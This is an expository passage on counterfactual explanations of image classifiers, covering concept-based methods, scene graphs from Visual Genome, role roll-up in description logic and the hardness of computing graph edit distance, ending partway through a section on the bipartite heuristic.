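# Counterfactual explanations of image classifiers by edits to scene graphs

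## What are a counterfactual explanation and a scene graph?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "bedroom" or "street", to a picture. Most are neural networks with millions of numerical parameters, and people can learn very little from reading them about why a picture got its label. One alternative is a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that changes the classifier's output, offered as the reason for the original output. A scene graph is a labelled graph whose nodes are the objects in an image and whose directed edges are the relations between them. When a counterfactual explanation uses a scene graph, it is a short list of edits to objects and relations rather than pixels. Much of the work combining the two comes from one group at the National Technical University of Athens.

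### The nearest input with a different label

The philosopher David Lewis analysed counterfactuals, sentences of the form "if S had been the case, Q would have been the case", as claims about the closest possible world in which S holds. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) applied this idea to automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their standard example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that she would have been offered the loan if she had earned £45,000. She can use this explanation without knowing anything about how the model works.

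Write f for the classifier, x for the input and d for a measure of distance between inputs. The counterfactual is then the x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ f(x).

In practice, Wachter and colleagues minimise a softer version, λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term penalises an output far from the target y′, and the second penalises distance from x. They increase the weight λ until the output is close enough to the target.

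The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict first-year law school grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, and looked for the change that would bring each student's prediction to the average. With plain squared distance, and with race held at its original value, one student with a grade average of 2.7 got a counterfactual average of 8.4, which no student has. They then divided each squared difference by the standard deviation of its variable. With the same network, the same student now needed a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1 instead of 18.3. The distance they recommend as a first choice adds up the absolute differences, each divided by the typical spread of its variable, because this tends to leave most variables unchanged, which keeps explanations short.

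Despite the title of their paper, the search uses the network's gradients (how the output changes with small changes to the input). Methods that draw on a model's internal values or gradients are usually called white-box, while black-box methods use only its outputs. Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues (2024), of the Athens group, work in the black-box setting in *Graph Edits for Counterfactual Explanations* because, they argue, many powerful models are proprietary and outsiders can reach them only through an interface.

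### Why nearness in pixels is not enough

On images, the same minimisation produces adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier now gives it a wrong label, often with high confidence. Wachter and colleagues admit that the adversarial change is "a counterfactual by a different name".

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives a reason why pixel searches tend to end this way. A classifier's training pictures fill a minute part of the space of all possible pixel values, and pictures of different classes lie far apart in it. A search for the closest point with another label will therefore probably stop well before it reaches a real picture of the other class, at an unfamiliar input near the original where the classifier extrapolates badly.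 A loan form with a handful of variables has a much smaller input space, and models extrapolate better there.

Freiesleben also reports a rival account by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), that adversarial changes exploit patterns which do predict the class in the training data but which people don't use. If they are right, an adversarial example could accurately show what changes the classifier's output and still be of no use to a human reader.

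Wachter and colleagues distinguish adversarial attacks from explanations in two ways. They blame attacks on poorly chosen distances, which spread tiny changes over many pixels, and add that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both answers. Su and colleagues had already shown that changing a single pixel, the sparsest possible change, is usually enough to move an image into at least one other class, yet such a change explains nothing. Adversarial images also still work after they are printed and photographed, even though the photographs are real images.

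Browne and Swift argue that the remaining difference is in what the variables mean. Income means something to the person reading the explanation, but the redness of one pixel doesn't. Mathematically, a vector of pixels and a vector of incomes are the same kind of object, so better optimisation can't supply the missing meaning.

Freiesleben disagrees about the definitions. On his account an adversarial example has to be misclassified, while a counterfactual may or may not be. A classifier that is always right would therefore have no adversarial examples, but one could still find a counterfactual for a picture of a 3 by looking for the nearest picture of a 9. He also points to image counterfactuals that Goyal and colleagues, and Poyiadzi and colleagues, produced without named concepts. His objection seems right as a matter of definition, but it weakens the claim about explanation less. A person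 who looks at two correctly classified pictures still has to work out which difference between them matters, and Freiesleben himself grants that the difference is semantic. But Browne and Swift argue for their claim from cases. Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024), in *Structure Your Data*, credit them with a formal proof that semantics separates counterfactuals from adversarial examples, when the only formal part of Browne and Swift's paper is the equivalence of the two minimisations.

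Browne and Swift saw two possible approaches, which were to find human concepts in the network's hidden units or to explain in terms of inputs that already carry meaning. Scene graphs are closer to the second, but in most of this work the classifier still takes pixels as input. The graph only describes the image, so the classifier can't label an edited graph directly. Testing an edit requires an image that fits the new graph. A retrieved counterfactual is a real image from an explanation dataset, a stock of annotated images that the classifier has already labelled. A generated counterfactual is a new image made by carrying out the edits on the original.

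### Scene graphs and where they come from

In *Image Retrieval Using Scene Graphs*, Johnson, Krishna and colleagues (2015) used scene graphs as search queries, such as one for a man standing on a white boat. The survey *Visual Relationship Detection using Scene Graphs* (2020) defines them formally. Given a set C of object classes, a set A of attributes and a set R of relation types, a scene graph is a pair G = (O, E). Each object in O has the form oᵢ = (cᵢ, Aᵢ), where cᵢ is one class from C and Aᵢ is a possibly empty subset of A. The edges E are a subset of O × R × O, so each edge is a triple, such as (man, riding, bike).

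The order inside a triple matters. *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) contrasts a dog chasing a man with a man chasing a dog, where the objects and the word for the relation are the same but the arrow is reversed. The definition above draws a relation as an edge, while the survey *Scene Graph Generation* (2022) draws both attributes and relations as nodes. This choice affects any count of edits, because deleting "riding" removes one edge under the first convention and a node with two edges under the second.

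Much of the work in this area depends on Visual Genome, a dataset of 108,249 images for which crowd workers wrote all the scene graphs. When Krishna and colleagues asked workers for graphs directly, the workers kept giving easy, common relations, such as a man wearing a shirt. So the team first had workers describe regions of each image in ordinary phrases, 50 per image. Other workers then turned the phrases into pieces of graph. From "woman in shorts is standing behind the man", a worker would take three objects, the attribute "standing", and the triples (woman, in, shorts) and (woman, behind, man). The team merged the pieces wherever two boxes covered the same object, after a worker had confirmed the match. They kept an attribute or relation if at least two of three workers voted for it.

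Visual Genome averages 21 objects, 18 attributes and 18 relations per image. Twenty-one objects form 420 ordered pairs, so nearly all pairs have no labeled relation. A missing edge often means only that nobody thought the relation was worth mentioning.

Free wording also gave the same thing several names, so Krishna and colleagues mapped the words to WordNet, a lexical database of English. Each WordNet entry, called a synset, stands for one meaning. The entries form a hierarchy from general to specific, in which "man" and "boy" both sit below "person". In *Structure Your Data*, Dimitriou and colleagues use this hierarchy to measure how far apart two concepts are. They weight each edit by the length of the shortest path between the two concepts, so turning a man into a woman has a lower weight than turning him into a helmet. They use these weights to calculate the graph edit distance, which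 is the lowest total weight of edits that turn one graph into another.

Relations fit the hierarchy less well than objects do. Many spatial relations consist of prepositions like "on" and "behind". WordNet doesn't cover prepositions, so Krishna and colleagues left them out of the mapping. WordNet does include verbs, but in over 100 separate trees.

If an image has no human-annotated scene graph, a scene graph generator can produce one. It outputs the objects in the image, each with a bounding box, and the relations between them (*A Comprehensive Survey of Scene Graphs*, 2021). Classical generators detect the objects and then recognise a relation for each pair. Open-vocabulary generators use language or vision models to go beyond a fixed list of labels, according to *SpatialThinker* (2025). In *ESCA*, Huang, Keoliya and colleagues (2025) trained an open-vocabulary generator on more than 87,000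 videos without human-labelled graphs, by matching its graphs against automatic captions.

General vision-language models also identify relations less accurately than objects. *SceneGraphVLM* (2026) tested such models on writing scene graphs from video. Without fine-tuning, the best of four small commercial models had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.186 on objects and 0.038 on relations under strict matching.

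### A parked car and a highway

Dimitriou and colleagues open *Graph Edits for Counterfactual Explanations* with two pictures. One shows a person standing in front of a parked car, which is safe, and the other shows a person in front of moving cars on a highway, which is unsafe. The table below shows one way to write them as graphs, ignoring the number of cars, and adds a made-up third scene for comparison.

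| Scene | Objects | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | person, car, street | car: parked | (person, in front of, car), (car, on, street) |
| Highway | person, car, highway | car: moving | (person, in front of, car), (car, on, highway), (person, on, highway) |
| Roadside | person, car, highway | car: moving | (person, beside, car), (car, on, highway), (person, beside, highway) |

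A list of objects and attributes captures much of the change from the parked car to the highway, with "street" becoming "highway" and "parked" becoming "moving". These are concept edits, which disregard relations. A user who read only those two edits would have a fair idea of why the label changed, but wouldn't know that the person is on the highway.

The roadside scene shows when that omission matters. It has the same objects and attributes as the highway scene, so a method that compares only concepts finds no difference between a person who watches the traffic go by and one who stands in its path. The scenes differ only by two relation edits, from "beside" to "in front of" and from "beside" to "on". Dimitriou and colleagues call the relationship between person, car and highway critical for the change of class. It surely is for a human judging safety, but it may not be for a particular classifier.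 A classifier that responds only to highways would label both scenes unsafe, and an explanation that named the person's position would then be wrong about that classifier.

Several properties that people tend to run together come apart in this example:

- Validity means that the label changes: the classifier does call the highway picture unsafe.
- Minimality means that no cheaper set of edits would have reached the target class.
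- Plausibility means that the changed scene could occur, as a person on a highway could and a car hovering above one could not.
- Actionability means that someone could bring the change about, for instance by stepping off the road.
- Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated edits are what changes this classifier's output, as opposed to something that came along with them, such as a wide strip of grey asphalt.

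Validity is easy to check but can be mistaken for faithfulness. Freiesleben gives the example of a rejected loan applicant with two counterfactuals, the closest one and a slightly more distant one that also changes her gender from female to male. Both are valid because the model ignores gender, but an applicant who received only the more distant one would conclude that she was rejected because of her gender. Wachter and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual which leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant to the decision. The risk of mistaking validity for faithfulness is inherent in retrieved counterfactuals. A real photograph of a person on a highway is valid and plausible from the start, but it will also differ from the original picture in light, camera angle and much else that no scene graph records, and any of these differences could have changed the label.

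## How do explanations that change only concepts work?

A counterfactual explanation that changes only concepts, such as by adding snow or replacing a cat with a dog, doesn't need a scene graph. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) looked for the concepts in the values that one of the classifier's layers computes. The Athens group treated the classifier as a black box and took the concepts from annotations of the images.

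### Concept vectors inside the network

Abid and colleagues try to explain a classifier's mistakes by looking for concepts whose addition or removal would correct the label, so the target class is always the correct one. For example, if a classifier calls a zebra an African hunting dog, they might find that adding more stripes would change the label to "zebra".

The method divides the network at one layer. The bottom part b turns an image x into a vector of activations b(x), and the top part t turns that vector into a probability for each class. In most experiments, the network was ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, divided just before its final layer.

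To find snow in this layer, they run 100 pictures with snow and 100 without through the bottom part and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activation vectors. The concept vector c for snow has length 1 and is perpendicular to the flat boundary between the groups, pointing to the snowy side. Kim and colleagues introduced such vectors in 2018 to measure how sensitive a class is to a concept. For any picture x, the score s = c·b(x) + φ, where φ is a constant from the linear classifier, measures how far the picture lies on the snowy side.

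Abid and colleagues did this for 170 concepts, which included objects (mirror), settings (street), textures (stripes) and image qualities (blurriness). They dropped two because their linear classifiers were right on less than 70% of held-out pictures. The vectors for the other 168 make up the concept bank.

Scores spread more widely for some concepts than for others, so they multiply each vector by d_max, the highest score for that concept in the pictures used to learn it. Adding one unit of redness then means adding the most redness seen in those pictures. Let C̃ be the matrix of these scaled vectors and w a list of amounts, one per concept. The explanation is the w that solves

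minimise L(y, t(b(x) + wC̃)) + α|w|₁ + β|w|₂ subject to w_min ≤ w ≤ w_max.

The loss L is small when the top part gives a high probability to the correct class y. The term |w|₁ is the sum of the absolute amounts. Like the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend, it leaves most amounts at zero. The term |w|₂ discourages large amounts.

The bounds on w keep the edits sensible. If a picture already has snow (s > 0), w_max for snow is 0, because missing snow can't explain the mistake. Otherwise w_max = (d_max − s)/d_max. For example, if d_max = 4 and s = −1, the limit is 1.25 units, which would raise the score from −1 to 4. Lower bounds similarly prevent removing a concept that is already absent. The search updates w by gradient descent and clips it to the bounds after each step. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per picture on one processor.

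Abid and colleagues illustrate why the bounds matter with a classifier whose training images of dogs showed water in one half and beds in the other. A simpler version without bounds, which tries one concept at a time, proposed adding water to a picture that already contained it.

These explanations edit an activation vector, which the top part of the real network then classifies. This helps faithfulness because the change in output is measured on the classifier being explained. But the edited vector may not correspond to any image. The bounds apply to each concept separately, so adding several similar concepts can still push the vector further than any training image would.

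### Tests with planted correlations

Checking such explanations requires knowing why a classifier fails, so Abid and colleagues built classifiers with known faults. They trained models to recognise five animals (cat, dog, bear, bird and elephant) from 750 images. In each of 20 scenarios, they planted a concept by showing one animal only with a particular object or setting during training, such as dogs only in snow. They then took 50 pictures of that animal without the planted concept that the model had misclassified, and checked whether the concept was among the three ranked highest in the explanation.

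On average, the procedure identified the planted concept for 95% of the pictures. Its weakest scenarios were dogs with grass (70%) and dogs with sand (76%). Trying each concept separately succeeded for 91% of the pictures, and picking concepts at random for 2%. CoCoX, an earlier method that Abid and colleagues had to reimplement from its paper, succeeded for 73%. On a control model trained without the planted correlation, the procedure identified the concept for only 4% of the pictures, which is good evidence that the explanations depend on the classifier and not just on the pictures.

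A missing concept can rank high for a picture even if its absence didn't cause the mistake. In the scenario with elephants and buildings, "building" was in the top three for every picture. But in a separate check on 50 pictures of each kind, the model was right on 72% of elephants without buildings and 82% of those with buildings. If the two samples were otherwise alike, the model would have made most of the mistakes even with a building in view. Snow mattered much more for the dogs, where accuracy was 12% without it and 76% with it.

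The experiment's design also favors the method, because Abid and colleagues retrained only the network's final layer and took the concept vectors from the layer directly below. The network could therefore learn a planted correlation only as a linear function of the activations in which they looked for it. Correlations that a network learns in its earlier layers may be harder to recover.

Abid and colleagues also made the test harder by planting the concept in only some of the training pictures. The method still found it in most scenarios once the share reached about 20%. In another test, they deleted the planted concept from the bank. Without "snow", the top five concepts for the dogs were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight. Without "bed", they were sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard. Abid and colleagues regard these as useful hints, and a user who knew about the planted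 beds would probably agree. But a user who didn't know about the snow could easily conclude that the classifier relies on mountains.

In another test, Abid and colleagues gradually turned 25 apple pictures grey. Granny Smith apples in the training data were always in colour. As the pictures lost their colour, the probability of the right label fell and the score for adding greenness rose, so the explanation agreed with the known change to the images.

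The medical tests had no planted fault against which to check the explanations. A classifier of skin conditions was trained on 259 images of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin and 24 on dark skin. It misclassified 24 test images of this condition on dark skin, and for 23 of them "dark skin type" was among the three concepts whose removal would help most. For a chest X-ray classifier trained only on frontal views, "lateral view" was the top concept to remove in all 150 side-view mistakes. Clinicians found the explanations plausible, but this is weaker evidence than identifying a planted fault. The skin explanations also sometimes included concepts such as "water" and "ashcan", which Abid and colleagues attributed to similar textures.

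The bank has no entries for relations. One could learn a vector for "person on a horse" from pictures of people on horses and people beside horses, if the layer's activations separate the two. But this vector would be a separate entry in the bank, unconnected to the entries for "person" and "horse".

More recent methods take their concepts from other sources. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes using natural-language concepts to change an image's embedding so that a classifier of private and public images changes its prediction. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) presents an image generator guided by a concept bottleneck model, a network that predicts named concepts before it predicts a label.

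### Matching two sets of concepts

The method in *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations* (Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) needs only the classifier's outputs and an explanation dataset. The paper defines this dataset as a set of pairs (xᵢ, Cᵢ), where xᵢ is an image that the classifier can take as input and Cᵢ is the set of concepts that describes the image. Dimitriou and colleagues credit the term "explanation dataset" to Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues.

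The cost of an edit comes from a hierarchy of concepts. In the paper's example, cats and dogs are mammals, ants are insects, and mammals and insects are animals. At the top is a universal concept, ⊤, that covers everything. As with the WordNet weights, the cost of replacing one concept with another is the length of the shortest path between them, so turning a cat into a dog has a cost of 2 (up to "mammal" and down again) and turning a cat into an ant has a cost of 4. Deleting a concept counts as replacing it with ⊤, and inserting one counts as replacing ⊤ with it. Adding a cat therefore has a cost of 3, and adding an unspecified animal has a cost of 1. Users can weight the steps differently if some changes are harder to make in practice.

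The distance between two images is the lowest total weight of the edits that turn one image's set of concepts into the other's. Finding it is a minimum-weight bipartite matching problem. The query image's concepts form one side and the other image's concepts form the other, and each possible pair has the weight of the edit that turns one concept into the other. The solution gives each concept exactly one partner, with the lowest total weight. If one set is smaller, copies of ⊤ can serve as dummy partners.

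As an illustration, suppose the query image contains a cat and an ant. The other image contains a dog, a bed and something that the annotator recorded only as "animal". Add to the hierarchy that a bed is furniture and that furniture sits directly below ⊤. The costs are then:

| Query image | Animal | Dog | Bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Ant | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| ⊤ (insertion) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

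In the best matching, the cat becomes a dog (2), the ant becomes the unspecified animal (2), and a bed is inserted (2), for a total of 6. Starting with the smallest entry in the table, which is inserting the animal (1), leads to a total of at least 8, because the best way to finish is then to turn the cat into a dog (2) and the ant into a bed (5). Standard algorithms find the best matching quickly even for much larger tables.

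With these costs, replacing a concept is never more expensive than deleting it and inserting the new one, because deletion followed by insertion is also a path between the two concepts, through ⊤. The matching therefore replaces as many concepts as possible. Filandrianos and colleagues noticed this effect in their results, where the retrieved images tended to have about as many objects as the query image.

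They don't simply retrieve the nearest image of the target class. They connect every pair of images a and b in the dataset and give the connection the cost

D(a, b) / |F(a) − F(b)|,

where D is the distance between the concept sets and F is the classifier's output. The explanation is the cheapest path from the query image to any image in the target class. A step is cheap if a small change in concepts goes with a large change in output. In one example the path from "bedroom" to "computer room" passes through an intermediate picture with an added person. Most paths should be short, since two steps that each cover half the distance and half the change in output cost twice as much together as one direct step.

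Filandrianos and colleagues tested their method on a dataset with a known bias, CLEVR-Hans3, which contains computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. One class consists of scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder, and the large cube is always grey in the training images. Their classifier scored 99% on validation images with the same bias, but its F1 score for this class was only 0.27 on test images with cubes of random colours. In their explanations of how to move images from another class into this one, "grey" and "large grey cube" were among the most frequent insertions.

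The explanation dataset for that result came from the test images, where the cubes have random colours, so the excess of grey has to come from the classifier. In the training images every large cube in this class is grey, so any image of the class retrieved from the training set would have had a grey cube whatever the classifier had learned.

### Folding relations into concepts

Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues (2023) extended this approach to relations in *Choose your Data Wisely*. They write the annotations in description logic, a formal language for stating facts about things and their kinds. It has names for individuals, concepts (such as Cat) and roles, which are relations such as "eating". One part of the knowledge base, the ABox, records facts about individuals, for example that *a* is a cat and is eating *b*. Another part, the TBox, holds the hierarchy of concepts and roles. The ABox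 for one image amounts to a scene graph with an extra node for the image.

A counterfactual explanation here consists of a real image c that the classifier puts in the target class and a set of edits that would make the query image's graph equal to the graph of c. The edits can insert, delete or replace both concepts and roles. The graph edit distance would give the best explanation, but computing it exactly is NP-hard, so the time needed can grow very quickly with graph size. Dervakos and colleagues used an exact graph algorithm for some of their computations, but for large datasets they propose role roll-up, which folds an object's relations into its concept description so that matching can be used instead.

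Suppose a has the relation r to b, and b is a C. The roll-up adds to the description of a the concept ∃r.C, which means "has the relation r to some C". Their example is a picture of a cat eating a fish that is in water, which becomes

{Cat, ∃eating.Fish}, {Fish, ∃in.Water}, {Water}.

The roll-up follows only outgoing edges, and only for one step. The cat's description therefore includes that it is eating a fish, but not that the fish is in water, and the fish's description does not include that it is being eaten.

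To compare two images, the algorithm first takes every pair of object descriptions, one from each image, and finds the matching between their concepts with the smallest total distance. It then uses these totals as the distances between objects in a second matching, which determines which object becomes which. The program does this once for all pairs of images in the explanation dataset. After that, explaining an image only requires searching the stored distances for the nearest image in the target class. Users can also forbid an edit by setting its distance to infinity, as Dervakos and colleagues suggest for turning an old person into a young one.

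The roll-up also changes which edits are small. Replacing the fish in the example with a bird takes one substitution in a scene graph. After the roll-up, the same replacement also changes the cat's description, from ∃eating.Fish to ∃eating.Bird. Replacing an object that many relations point to therefore takes more edits than replacing an isolated one.

Dervakos and colleagues describe their explanations as guaranteed to be valid, as any retrieved counterfactual is, but they acknowledge that they could not edit the query image to see whether its label would change. For example, if the query shows a wild animal in a forest and the nearest image of a domestic animal is set in a bedroom, the explanation is to replace "forest" with "bedroom". They suggest that a user could follow up by giving the classifier pictures of wild animals in bedrooms. Abid and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness,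 since it tests the exact edit on the classifier but has no picture to go with it. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) later used an image generator to make concept edits to the picture itself.

### What people judged in the user study

Dervakos and colleagues compared their retrieved images with those from the white-box method that Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues presented in *Making Heads or Tails* (2022). The comparison used two classifiers and CUB, a dataset of bird photographs with detailed annotations. Each of 33 evaluators saw an image of a bird and two counterfactual images, one from each method, and chose the one semantically closer to the first bird, disregarding posture and background.

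| Classifier | Dervakos and colleagues | Vandenhende and colleagues | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.93% | 14.65% | 50.42% |
| VGG-16 | 23.65% | 13.68% | 62.67% |

Of the answers that expressed a preference, about 70% favoured the black-box method for the first classifier and 63% for the second. Dervakos and colleagues claim only that the two methods performed about equally, since the retrieved images were often similar and sometimes identical. Equal performance is still a respectable result for a method that does not use the classifier's internals.

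However, they conclude from the study that users find their explanations understandable and satisfactory, but they didn't ask the evaluators about either. The evaluators judged how similar two birds looked, which is close to what the algorithm is designed to optimise. They didn't judge whether the listed edits were the reason for the classifier's decision. Vandenhende and colleagues had tested their own method more demandingly, by using its explanations to teach people to tell bird species apart.

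### Counting edits over many images

One explanation may depend on the peculiarities of one retrieved photograph. Filandrianos and colleagues therefore add up the edits over a whole group of images, for instance everything that the classifier calls a bedroom. They define the importance of a concept C as

(number of edits that introduce C − number of edits that remove C) / number of images in the group.

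One worked example uses a group of three images and the target class "veterinarian's office". The edits turn an insect into a cat, turn a human into a cat, insert a human and delete a sofa. The importance of "cat" is 2/3, and that of "insect" and "sofa" is −1/3 each. "Human" gets 0 because one edit adds it and another removes it. An importance of 0 can therefore mean either that the concept never appears in the edits or that it is added in some images and removed in others. Broad concepts also tend to rank high in the published charts because their counts include those of the narrower concepts under them.

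Filandrianos and colleagues used photographs from COCO, a dataset with labelled objects, to explain a scene classifier trained on Places, a large collection of pictures of rooms and landscapes. The edits from "bedroom" to "kitchen" mostly removed beds, other furniture and animals, and added refrigerators. The edits from "bedroom" to "veterinarian's office" added cats and dogs but didn't remove beds, and the edits towards "computer room" often added people but never computers. The researchers infer that the classifier associates beds with veterinarian's offices, and that people affect its "computer room" classification more than laptops do.

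Neither inference is safe. The researchers selected the COCO images by their labels, and nearly all of them contained a bed or a dining table. An image classified as a veterinarian's office was therefore quite likely to contain a bed, whether or not the classifier associates beds with real veterinarian's offices. Three of the five main groups of images were also chosen to contain a person. When the researchers looked at the images classified as computer rooms, they found people working in rooms that resembled laboratories. The classifier may have responded to the look of the room, which the object labels don't record.

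Dervakos and colleagues raised this problem and repeated the analysis with images and annotations from Visual Genome. The counts were very similar, so they conclude that the biases come from the classifier and not from the explanation dataset. This check helps detect errors in the annotations, but it is weaker at detecting bias in the photographs, because many of Visual Genome's photographs are also in COCO.

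Dervakos and colleagues also applied the counts to relations. They chose drivers and pedestrians as the classes because objects alone can't separate them: both appear in pictures with people and motorbikes or bicycles. Visual Genome's relations were too few and too inconsistent for this, so they collected 190 pictures of riders and 69 of people with parked vehicles from the web, and annotated them with a scene graph generator. Riding a wheeled vehicle was by far the most frequent addition when changing pedestrian to driver, followed by wearing a helmet. The roll-up can evidently capture a relation that distinguishes two groups of images. But they sorted the pictures into the two classes by hand, so the result describes their sorting and not what any image classifier has learned.

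The paper's last experiment, on a classifier that diagnoses COVID-19 from recordings of coughs, found a bias that could be traced to the training data. Changing the speaker from male to female was one of the most common edits towards a positive diagnosis, and 42% of the women in the training data were positive, compared with 27% of the men. The same table gives "symptom" an importance of −1.298, which by the paper's definition means that the edits remove symptoms, but the text describes it as the top insertion. At least one of the two must be wrong, and readers can't tell which from the summed counts alone.

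### What a set leaves out

A set contains each member only once, so under the definition of Filandrianos and colleagues, a room with one cat and a room with five have the same description, {Cat}, and the distance between them is 0. Their computer room example adds one person in the first step and two more people with two more laptops in the second. The definition can't represent these repeated additions, so their program presumably kept duplicates. The roll-up of Dervakos and colleagues, as written, has the same problem, because two objects with identical descriptions merge into one. The concept ∃eating.Fish also applies equally to a cat eating one fish and a cat eating several.

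Keeping duplicates would restore the number of objects, but not the links between them. Suppose a picture shows a cat and two fish, one in water and one in a bowl. Whichever fish the cat is eating, the roll-up gives

{Cat, ∃eating.Fish}, {Fish, ∃in.Water}, {Fish, ∃in.Bowl}, {Water}, {Bowl}.

The distance between the two versions is 0, so if a classifier gave them different labels, the explanation would be an empty list of edits. In *U-CECE*, Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues (2026), from the same Athens group, accept that plain concept sets are fast to compare but miss relational context. In a scene graph, the two versions differ by one edge from the cat to a particular fish.

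## How is the smallest edit to a scene graph found?

Graph edit distance can distinguish the two pictures of the cat and its fish because it compares whole graphs rather than collections of separate descriptions. Computing it exactly is slow, so the Athens group approximates it with a matching heuristic, then trains a neural network to imitate the heuristic.

### Six edits and their costs

Each edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one node or one edge. Substituting a node changes its label, for example from "cat" to "dog", but leaves its edges in place. Deleting a node also means deleting its edges, because an edge must have two ends.

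Dimitriou (2022), in *Scene Graph Retrieval for Counterfactual Explanations Using Graph Neural Networks*, a diploma thesis from the Athens group, takes her definition from the paper by Sanfeliu and Fu that introduced the measure in 1983:

GED(G₁, G₂) = min Σ c(eᵢ),

where c(eᵢ) is the cost of an edit and the minimum is over all sequences of edits that turn G₁ into a copy of G₂. A copy has the same labels and connections, regardless of the order in which someone lists the nodes.

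The edit costs come from WordNet paths, as they do for concept sets. Dimitriou used them for relations as well as objects, so she first removed every node and edge without a WordNet synset. This should have removed many spatial relations, since Krishna and colleagues left prepositions out of their mapping to WordNet. But the group's published examples include edges labelled "on", so some spatial relations survived.

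One of her examples shows how the edit costs affect which images are nearest. The query image shows a herd of sheep. The nearest image, at a distance of 24, shows a different animal in very similar relations. The next two, at 48 and 55, show sheep but also contain extra objects that the edits have to delete. The fourth, at 79, has trees in place of sheep in a graph of almost the same shape. A picture of a bathroom floor also has a graph of roughly that shape, but its distance is 172 because a tile is much further from a sheep in WordNet than a tree is.

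To explain why a classifier gave an image the label A, one looks for the image in the explanation dataset that solves

minimise GED(G_query, G) subject to f(image of G) ≠ A.

In *Structure Your Data*, Dimitriou and colleagues choose the target class that the classifier most often confuses with A, if the images have true labels. Visual Genome has no such labels, so they accept any class other than A. The classifier affects the search only by ruling out images with the label A. The distance between two images is the same for every classifier, whereas in the earlier method of Filandrianos and colleagues, a step counted as shorter if it changed the classifier's output by a large amount.

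### A person and two motorbikes

In an appendix, Dimitriou and colleagues describe a person on a motorbike in a store, with a second motorbike on the street outside. A viewer would probably guess that the person is a customer trying out a motorbike. In another scene, the person could be riding the motorbike on the street while the one in the store has no rider.

| | Scene 1 | Scene 2 |
|---|---|---|
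| Edges | person → motorbike 1 (riding), motorbike 1 → store (in), motorbike 2 → road (on) | person → motorbike 2 (riding), motorbike 1 → store (in), motorbike 2 → road (on) |
| Concepts | person, motorbike, motorbike, store, road | the same |
| After role roll-up | {Person, ∃riding.Motorbike}, {Motorbike, ∃in.Store}, {Motorbike, ∃on.Road}, {Store}, {Road} | the same |
| Triples | (person, riding, motorbike), (motorbike, in, store), (motorbike, on, road) | the same |

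As with the cat and its fish, comparing the concepts or the rolled-up descriptions gives a distance of 0, and so does comparing the triples.

Now suppose every edge edit counts as 1. The graph edit distance is 2, one for deleting the "riding" edge to motorbike 1 and one for inserting a "riding" edge to motorbike 2. A single edit can't be enough, because both scenes have the same number of nodes, the same number of edges and the same collection of labels. One insertion or deletion would change the number of nodes or edges, and one substitution would change the collection of labels.

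The numbers 1 and 2 are not part of the graphs, so one could also match each motorbike in the first scene with the other motorbike in the second. The "riding" edge stays where it is, but the motorbike with the rider has to move from the store to the road, and the one without a rider has to move from the road to the store. Each move takes one deletion and one insertion, for a total of 4 edits. Turning the store into a road and the road into a store doesn't help either. It would save two of the edge edits, but the other two would remain, and the changes to the nodes would add to the total.

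The list of edits has to identify each motorbike individually. Dimitriou and colleagues summarise edits over many images by counting the triples inserted and deleted. In that summary, the two edits cancel out, because one deletes (person, riding, motorbike) and the other inserts the same triple.

### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

Once a program has decided what happens to every node, the edge edits follow. But there are many possible combinations of decisions, since each node in the first graph can turn into any node in the second or disappear. There are 130,922 combinations for two graphs with seven nodes each, and about 307 trillion for two with fifteen each. The scene graphs in the group's experiments average about seven nodes in one dataset and about fifteen in the other. Search algorithms can skip many of the combinations, but their running time can still grow exponentially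 with the size of the graphs.

Computing graph edit distance is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems for which none is known, such as deciding whether a large graph L contains a smaller graph S. If every edit costs 1, the distance from S to L is at least the difference between their total numbers of nodes and edges, because each edit changes that total by at most one. The distance equals that difference exactly when insertions alone can turn S into L, which means that L contains S. A fast way to compute the distance would therefore also solve the containment problem quickly.

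Computing graph edit distance is APX-hard, according to *Eugene* (2024), a paper on estimating the distance. This means that unless P = NP, no fast (polynomial-time) algorithm can guarantee an answer within whatever percentage of the true distance a user asks for.

Matching two sets of concepts is much easier than matching two graphs because each pairing has a fixed cost, which makes it a linear assignment problem. Riesen, Fischer and Bunke, in *Combining Bipartite Graph Matching and Beam Search for Graph Edit Distance Approximation*, classify exact graph edit distance as a quadratic assignment problem, in which costs depend on two pairings at once. For example, the "riding" edge between the person and the motorbike in the first scene stays unchanged only if the object matched to the person in the second scene is riding the object matched to the motorbike.

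Peng, Choi and Xu point out that two graphs can have several equally good node matchings. An image can therefore have several equally small explanations, and the user sees whichever one the program finds.

### The bipartite heuristic

The usual shortcut is to turn the quadratic problem back into a linear one. Riesen and Bunke, in *Improving Approximate Graph Edit Distance by Means of a Greedy Swap Strategy*, describe a square table of costs for substituting, deleting and inserting nodes. Each entry is the cost of the node edit plus an estimate of the cost of matching the node's edges. If the graphs have n and m nodes, the table needs n + m rows and columns to allow for deleting every node of the first graph and inserting every node of the second.

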